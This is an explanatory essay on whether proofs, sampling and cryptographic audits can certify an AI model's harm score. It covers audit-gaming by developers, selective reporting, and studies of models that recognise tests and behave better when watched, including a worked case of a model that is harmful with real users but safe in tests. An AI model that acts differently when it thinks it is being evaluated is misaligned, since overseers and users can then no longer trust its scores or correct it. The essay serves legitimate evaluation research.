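No checker can always tell whether a program will ever output "harmful". If one could, it could also tell whether any program Q ever finishes, because someone could write a new program that runs Q, discards its output, and then outputs "harmful" only if Q finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell whether a program finishes for every possible program.

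This is not the main obstacle to certifying the 4%. A judge with fixed weights and an input limit of 1,024 tokens stops after a limited number of operations. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, it has about 10⁵⁴²⁸ possible full-length inputs. Nobody could try them all, but the number is finite, so a program could in principle decide any precisely defined property of the judge's outputs. Size still makes claims about every input very hard to check in practice. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

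The 4% figure covers only 10,000 replies. If each has a settled reference label, the correct labels are one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, and a trivial program could print the right one. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. But nobody has written down a mathematical condition for "harmful" that would pick out the right list, so nobody can prove that a given list is correct.

An evaluator could define "harmful" to mean, for example, that at least two of three named toxicologists signed a label calling the output harmful. A program can check signatures, so a proof could then establish that a verdict matches this definition. But the proof would only establish what the toxicologists said, and they could still be wrong about whether the recipe works.

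Mathematics sometimes captures an ordinary idea almost perfectly. Barwise's example is area, which the Lebesgue integral models so well that people can treat theorems about the integral as facts about areas. He was much less hopeful about modelling users and their surroundings, and called modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. Whether a reply is harmful depends on the user and their surroundings.

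Rice's theorem does matter when a program can run for an unlimited time. Suppose a company lets an AI agent write and run its own scripts, and wants a filter that decides whether a script will ever email customer data to an outsider. No filter can be right about every possible script. (Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but they have far too many possible states for this to help.) The company has several ways round the problem:

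- It can stop every script after a fixed number of steps, so that a trial run in a sandbox settles what the script does on a given input.
- It can reject any script that the filter can't decide, at the cost of rejecting some safe ones.
- It can require the agent to supply a proof with each script.

The last option works because the theorem rules out a single method for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. Execution proofs also avoid the problem because they concern a single run that has already finished.

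### Theorems that assume the right answer

Some recent theorems seem to guarantee more than an execution proof does. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum describe how to train a model to prove that its answers are right. The model exchanges messages with a fixed verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer.

They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. As proof, it supplies the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

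84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. The verifier has confirmed the answer without needing to know how often the model makes mistakes.

The general definition uses a function F that gives the correct answer F(x) to each question x. The verifier is sound if, for every question x and every wrong answer y ≠ F(x), no model can make it accept y with more than a small probability. Soundness therefore covers each question separately, even when the model is trying to deceive the verifier, whereas an accuracy score is an average over many questions.

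Amit and colleagues can prove that the verifier is sound because F, the greatest common divisor, has an exact definition. To certify harm, an evaluator would have to replace F with H and find a verifier that rejects every wrong label. A judge model could read the arguments and act as the verifier, but the evaluator would then need a proof that no argument could make the model label a working poison recipe harmless. Nobody has such a proof for a language model, and users regularly find prompts that make models break their rules.

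*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, includes human judgement in its theorem. Two models debate the answer to a question too long for a person to work through. A verifier settles the dispute by asking a person a few small questions. The number of questions stays the same however long the task is, and the honest model doesn't need much more computation than solving the problem takes.

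Suppose two models disagree about whether any of a contract's 1,000 clauses lets the seller raise the price without notice. One answers that none does, and the other cites clause 612. A person can then settle the dispute by reading that one clause instead of all 1,000. If the second model's claim is false, the person will see that clause 612 doesn't allow such an increase.

The mathematics models the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The simpler version of the theorem assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. A more realistic version lets the oracle's answers vary at random, as people's do, but requires that small changes in the probability of each answer don't have a large effect on the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the main theorem for this version in Lean.

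The Lean proof treats the oracle as a given, so it doesn't establish whether the oracle's answers are right. If people consistently misread clause 612, the model that repeats their mistake wins the debate, and the theorem still holds. The method could reduce the dispute over the poison story to one question, such as whether a stated dose is lethal. A toxicologist is more likely to get that right than a general reader is to judge the whole story correctly, and an evaluator can measure how often toxicologists answer such questions correctly. This gain is limited to questions that break down into steps people can judge. It is much less clear how to break down the question of whether advice is good for a particular person.

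### Checking a proof and relying on a record

Supporters of proof can argue that it gives a different kind of trust from a judge's record, because a reader who checks a proof doesn't have to care who wrote it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) includes appendix proofs that its authors wrote with substantial help from Claude Fable 5.1 and then verified themselves. Readers can also check these proofs without knowing how often the model makes mathematical mistakes. Rerunning a judge with the same settings only reproduces its verdict and doesn't show whether that verdict is correct.

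A proof system also gives a much stronger guarantee than any test record could. If a judge made no mistakes on 10,000 labelled replies, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To support an error rate as low as Sable's 2⁻¹⁰³ in the same way, an evaluator would need about 3 × 10³¹ labelled replies without a mistake, which would take about a million billion years at a billion replies a second.

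The guarantee also covers deliberate attacks, whereas a record covers only the kinds of cases in the sample. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. An ordinary test drive would never reveal the fault, but someone who wanted to destroy the car would look for it. Similarly, a developer with access to the judge can search for wording that makes it return "harmless".

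The best reply is that trust in proofs depends on experience too. Nobody has proved that the hash functions in these systems are secure. People trust them because experts have tried to break them and failed, but experts sometimes succeed later. Researchers found two files with the same hash for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017, after years of widespread use. *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, describes an attack on a standard proof system that combines sum-check with the Fiat–Shamir transform. For any hash function the system uses, an attacker can construct a program for which the verifier accepts a false result. The attack requires a specially designed program, so it doesn't directly threaten a proof about an ordinary judge. But cryptographers had previously found such failures only in protocols designed to fail.

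Engineers also rely on track records where they have no proof. De Millo and colleagues mention the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm, which programmers used for years because it worked better than the original, before anyone could explain why. Smith describes a proof of correctness as at best "added insurance" on top of experience with a program in use.

Both kinds of trust therefore rest partly on experience, but on very different amounts of it. Banks and browsers depend on the same few hash functions, so many experts try to break them, and a failure would soon become widely known. A judge's record may come from a few hundred labels by one evaluator, and nobody may notice for years that the judge misses recipes in fiction. A proof is clearly the stronger evidence for the execution claim, but the semantic claim can't be proved without a definition of harm, so an evaluator can't reject a sample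 of 500 labels there for being less certain than a proof.

### The browser padlock

Even an accurate certificate can mislead people who don't know what it covers. Web browsers long displayed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. The padlock meant only that outsiders couldn't read or alter the traffic, so a dishonest site could have one too.

Google researchers Emanuel von Zezschwitz, Serena Chen and Emily Stark surveyed 1,880 people about the padlock for *"It builds trust with the customers"* (2022) and found that 89% had misconceptions about its meaning. Many took it as a sign that the site itself was secure and trustworthy. Google's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research understood precisely what the padlock meant, even though the company had redesigned it in 2016. Nearly all phishing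 sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also used HTTPS and so displayed the padlock. In September 2023, Chrome replaced it on desktop computers with a two-slider icon, which people are more likely to associate with settings than with safety.

An attestation of the 4% could mislead people in a similar way. It protects the verdicts from tampering, as HTTPS protects web traffic, but readers may conclude that the verdicts are true. The comparison has limits, since the survey asked ordinary internet users about a small icon, while a regulator with a technical report has more time and better advice. But many people will see the figure only in a press release or sales brochure, next to the word "verified".

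Experts can make the mistake too. De Millo and colleagues warned that when designers believe a program is provably right, they remove safeguards. The designers of the programming language Euclid made no special provision for handling errors at run time because they expected every program to be verified. An evaluator with proofs of all 10,000 verdicts might likewise stop having people label a sample, and so lose its only way of finding out how often the judge is wrong.

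## Whether a certified score holds for the model people use

Suppose an evaluator has proofs of all 10,000 verdicts and knows from a human-labeled sample how often the judge is wrong. The score still describes only the model's replies to those 10,000 prompts. Customers will send millions of other prompts, perhaps after the developer has changed something, and they need to know whether the score holds for those too.

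### 99% in the audit, under 30% afterwards

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied protocols that let a company prove that its model is accurate or fair without revealing the model. In their main example, an insurer uses a model to approve or deny claims. A typical protocol has three steps:

1. The auditor sends the insurer a set of test cases with the correct answers, or both sides agree on a public dataset.
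2. The insurer commits to its model.
3. The insurer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model gets, say, 95% of the cases right.

The insurer therefore sees the test before it has to settle on a model. If the insurer saves money by denying claims, it can build a model that answers the test cases correctly and denies nearly everyone else. Luck and colleagues built models of this kind and report that one could be certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit data and score under 30% on fresh cases from the same source. Guessing would score about 50% on questions with two possible answers, so the model had learned to give wrong answers outside the test.

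The cryptography worked as designed. Let f(h, S) = 1 if model h passes on the test cases S, and F(h) = 1 if it performs well on the whole population that S came from. The auditor wants to know F(h), but the proof's soundness only rules out a false claim about f(h, S) for one particular S. The commitment ensures that the insurer later serves the model it certified, but here that is the bad model.

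A proof of correct training doesn't expose the manipulation, because the insurer can train the model correctly on manipulated data. Two standard statistical tests, which compare the averages and spreads of the training and audit data, didn't detect it either. The attack worked even when the company knew only a small fraction of the test cases. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Any scheme that certifies a score on a public benchmark has this weakness, because the developer already has the questions.

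Most of the evidence comes from decision trees, which sort cases by asking yes-or-no questions. The results for neural networks are preliminary and show a smaller gap. On US employment data, networks averaged 88.8% on the audit cases and 69.8% on others. The gap might be smaller still for a harm score, since a language model that has learned to refuse 10,000 known prompts will probably refuse many similar ones. But a four-point gap is enough to let a developer publish "4% harmful" for a model that gives harmful replies to 8% of new prompts.

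Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a related problem with certified robustness, which proves that small changes to an input can't change a classifier's answer. They warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness could create security risks.

### Committing first and sampling second

Luck and colleagues repair the protocol by changing the order:

1. The company commits to its model.
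2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random and sends them.
3. The company proves that the committed model passes on those cases.

The order matters for the same reason as in Freivalds' check. Once the model is fixed, the company can't fit it to the sample, so the ordinary mathematics of sampling applies. One of the nine earlier schemes, by Daniel Kang and colleagues, used this order. It also required both sides to put down a deposit, and a company that failed to prove its claimed accuracy would lose its deposit. But the scheme's formal guarantee covered only the test set.

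Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, provides the missing step from the test set to the population. Suppose the auditor draws n prompts independently. Let p̂ be the share of replies that the judge flags in this sample, and p the share it would flag across all the prompts the auditor could have drawn. The chance that p̂ and p differ by at least ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for ε. With 10,000 prompts,

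ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014.

The margin is therefore about 1.4 percentage points either way, and a score of 4% means p is probably between 2.6% and 5.4%. Hoeffding's bound holds for any value of p, so it gives a wider range than necessary for rare events. A calculation designed for yes-or-no results gives about 3.6% to 4.4%. Halving the Hoeffding margin takes four times as many prompts. With only 1,000 prompts, the Hoeffding margin would be 4.3 points, more than the score itself.

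All of this concerns p, the share of replies the judge would flag. The bound would be equally valid for a judge that flagged replies at random. For a judge that passes only 96% of harmless replies, the corrected estimate was zero, well outside the range of 2.6% to 5.4%. Testing a million prompts would narrow the range around the judge's figure without bringing it any closer to the true share of harmful replies. To get closer, the evaluator has to use human labels to correct for the judge's errors.

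The repaired protocol also needs a margin, δ, for chance variation in the test cases. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most t, the model passes when its measured error is at most t + δ, and the auditor can then conclude that its true error is at most t + 2δ. With 10,000 cases and a δ of two percentage points, Luck and colleagues calculate at most a 0.1% chance of failing a model that meets the limit, and the same chance of passing one with a true error above t + 2δ. That margin is small enough for a test of 95% accuracy, but it makes the test weak for rare harms. With a limit of 3%, a model could pass with a measured flag rate of 5%, and the auditor could conclude only that the true rate was no more than 7%. With 40,000 cases, those figures fall to 4% and 5%.

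The prompts also have to be independent. An evaluator might write 100 scenarios and reword each one 100 times. If the model treats every version of a scenario alike, the 10,000 prompts count as only 100, and the margin grows to almost 14 points.

The auditor can't reuse prompts once the company has seen them. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data for each audit, using further cryptography to keep the test cases hidden while the audit runs, or auditing continuously on real users' queries. An enclave could also hide the auditor's questions from the company.

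### Twenty tries and one certificate

Fresh prompts don't stop a developer from choosing which result to publish. Suppose a model is unfit for release, but each of 20 combinations of judge and rubric has a 5% chance of passing it anyway. If the 20 results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The developer can publish only the one that passed. Its attestation is valid because the judge did give these verdicts using this rubric, but readers never learn about the 19 failures.

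Judges that score the same replies tend to agree, so the chance would usually be below 64%. If all 20 always agreed, the chance would still be 5%. But the developer doesn't have to rely on luck, since it can include a rubric it already knows is lenient.

Repeating the test with the same judge and picking the lowest result can also lower the score, especially if the test is short. If the judge would flag 4% of replies in the long run, the lowest score from 20 separate tests of 500 prompts each would average about 2.5%. With 10,000 prompts in each test, it would average about 3.6%.

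A reader who knew about all 20 attempts could allow for them. One standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk, here 5%, by the number of attempts. Each attempt would then have to meet a standard that an unfit model has only a 0.25% chance of meeting, so the chance that an unfit model passes at least once in 20 attempts is at most 5%. But it is hard to find out how many attempts there were.

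The developer can help by committing to a plan before the auditor draws any prompts. The plan would name the model, the judge, the rubric, the number of prompts, the pass mark and the rule for unusable verdicts. But the developer could commit to 20 plans and reveal only the one that succeeded, so the commitments must go in a public log where readers can count them.

The auditor can make sure the log is complete by controlling the prompts. It releases a new set only after a plan appears in the log, and it records a failure if no result follows. The developer can still test judges privately with its own prompts and learn which one is lenient. To prevent that, the auditor should either choose the judge or measure the judge's errors on the sampled replies.

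Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to change a result, so a log also needs rules for corrections. Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, in the system card that reports the model's test results. An improved filter found three more problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version with several agents working together, the filter flagged 11 problems. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran those problems again. Eight of the new answers were correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Both rules are defensible, but a developer that can choose between them after seeing the results can choose the higher score. An attestation of the original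 83.97% would have stayed valid after the correction, because it would have covered the grading and not how the model found its answers.

### Models that recognise a test

A score can also be misleading when the developer is honest, if the model behaves better when its input looks like a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each of 12 models answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

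These figures show what models can do when asked. They don't show whether models think about tests unprompted, or act differently when they do. Ratings also depended on which model produced the transcript. In one experiment, this accounted for about 11% of the variation, and every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* already reported evidence in 2025 that models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train the company's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this belief made covert actions rarer,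 so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Developers and evaluators have since withheld results for this reason. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that the results probably didn't represent the model's behaviour in a real situation, because it often wrote that it was in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined that year to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

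Anthropic tried to measure how recognising a test affects Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with that recognition. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) and to help with misuse, while other evaluations changed little. Anthropic concludes that the model may be more likely to take part in misuse in real life than its tests suggest. A more reassuring explanation it offers is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. thezvi thinks it shouldn't be hard to tell which explanation is right, and adds that the suppression had little effect on the model's unspoken awareness of being tested.

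Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a crude measure. According to the web page *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview did so about 30% more than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. This finding conflicts with the 2025 result for o3, and the effect may well differ between models and tests.

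As a worst case, suppose a model never gives a harmful reply when it takes a prompt for a test, but gives one 20% of the time otherwise. It recognises 80% of test prompts and mistakes 20% of real prompts for tests. In the evaluation, it treats 20% of the prompts as real and gives harmful replies to 20% of those, so its score is 4% harmful replies. With real users, it treats 80% of prompts as real, and 16% of its replies are harmful. Nobody has shown that a current model behaves this consistently, but the assumed ability to recognise tests is roughly what Li and colleagues measured.

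No proof of execution can detect a model that behaves differently in tests. Such a model is still a single function with a single set of weights. It computes a harmless reply to one input and a harmful reply to another, and both computations are correct. The commitment, signature and proof therefore can't be used to distinguish it from a model that behaves consistently.

Sampling can help when a model might recognize test prompts, a problem that proof can't solve. If an auditor draws the test prompts at random from real ones and presents them in exactly the same way, the input contains no clue that it is a test. The model will treat the same share of prompts as tests in the audit and in real use, and Hoeffding's bound applies to it as it does to any other model. Recognition causes trouble only because test prompts usually come from a different population than real ones.

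Making artificial tests look real is difficult, however. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of a conversation with newly generated ones, and traces of the original model remained. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes another approach, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. But this method requires access to the weights, which an auditor who sees only commitments and proofs doesn't have.

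### From the audited weights to the served reply

A proof or an enclave can tie each served reply to the audited weights, which stops a developer from swapping the model after the audit. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this link also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. A user who receives a poison recipe can use the signed reply to show a regulator that a model with a good score produced it.

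Such evidence would address part of Tang's complaint about inspections that outsiders can't confirm. So far, the law requires less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require them to prove that the model they serve is the one they assessed. Schnabl and colleagues note that officials often lack the technical information they need to judge auditing tools.

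Even with such proof, the same weights can behave very differently in different products. A reply depends on the user's message, the system prompt, the earlier conversation, any documents or search results supplied to the model, and the settings that control how it chooses words. An audit fixes only some of these. If the auditor tested the model with a system prompt containing an instruction to refuse dangerous requests, and a shop later replaces that prompt with one about selling shoes, the hash of the weights doesn't change. The developer could include the system prompt in the audited material, but would then need a new audit for every business that writes its own.

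Tools further widen the gap between the model that was audited and the one people use. A model that can only write text might describe how to evade a refund limit, whereas the refund agent with access to a payment system sent the money. The developer can commit to a list of tools and the code that connects them, but not to what a website will contain next month. Memory causes a similar problem. Schnabl and colleagues start each user's session in a fresh enclave with empty memory, so nothing carries over from earlier users. But many commercial assistants remember past conversations, and an audit that starts each test with empty memory doesn't cover what they do after months of use.

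The score can also change because the users change. Suppose the judge flags 2% of replies to ordinary prompts and 42% of replies to people who persistently try to get round the model's rules. If those people sent 5% of the audit prompts, the score is 4%. If their share later rises to 15%, perhaps because someone has published a method that works, the score becomes 8%, even with the same weights, judge and system prompt. Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points doesn't cover this change, because it applies only to the mix of prompts that the auditor sampled.

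Updates raise the opposite problem. Any change to the weights changes their hash, so the audit no longer covers the served model after even a harmless repair. The developer then has to repeat the audit or ask readers to accept that the change doesn't matter. The main expense of repeating it is labelling rather than computing. At the prices given earlier, 500 expert labels cost $12,500, so a developer that labelled a new sample for every weekly update would spend $650,000 a year. It would be cheaper to run a full audit for each major version and a smaller one after each minor change, and to state which audit each published score came from.

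The auditor could instead sample the replies served to users, a form of the continuous auditing that Luck and colleagues suggest. The developer would log a commitment to every signed reply, and the auditor would pick entries at random for the judge and a human panel to assess. The developer couldn't prepare for these prompts, the model couldn't distinguish them from other real prompts, and the sample would include whatever system prompts, tools and updates were in use that week. But users would have to let auditors read some of their conversations, and the audit could find a harmful reply only after someone had received it.
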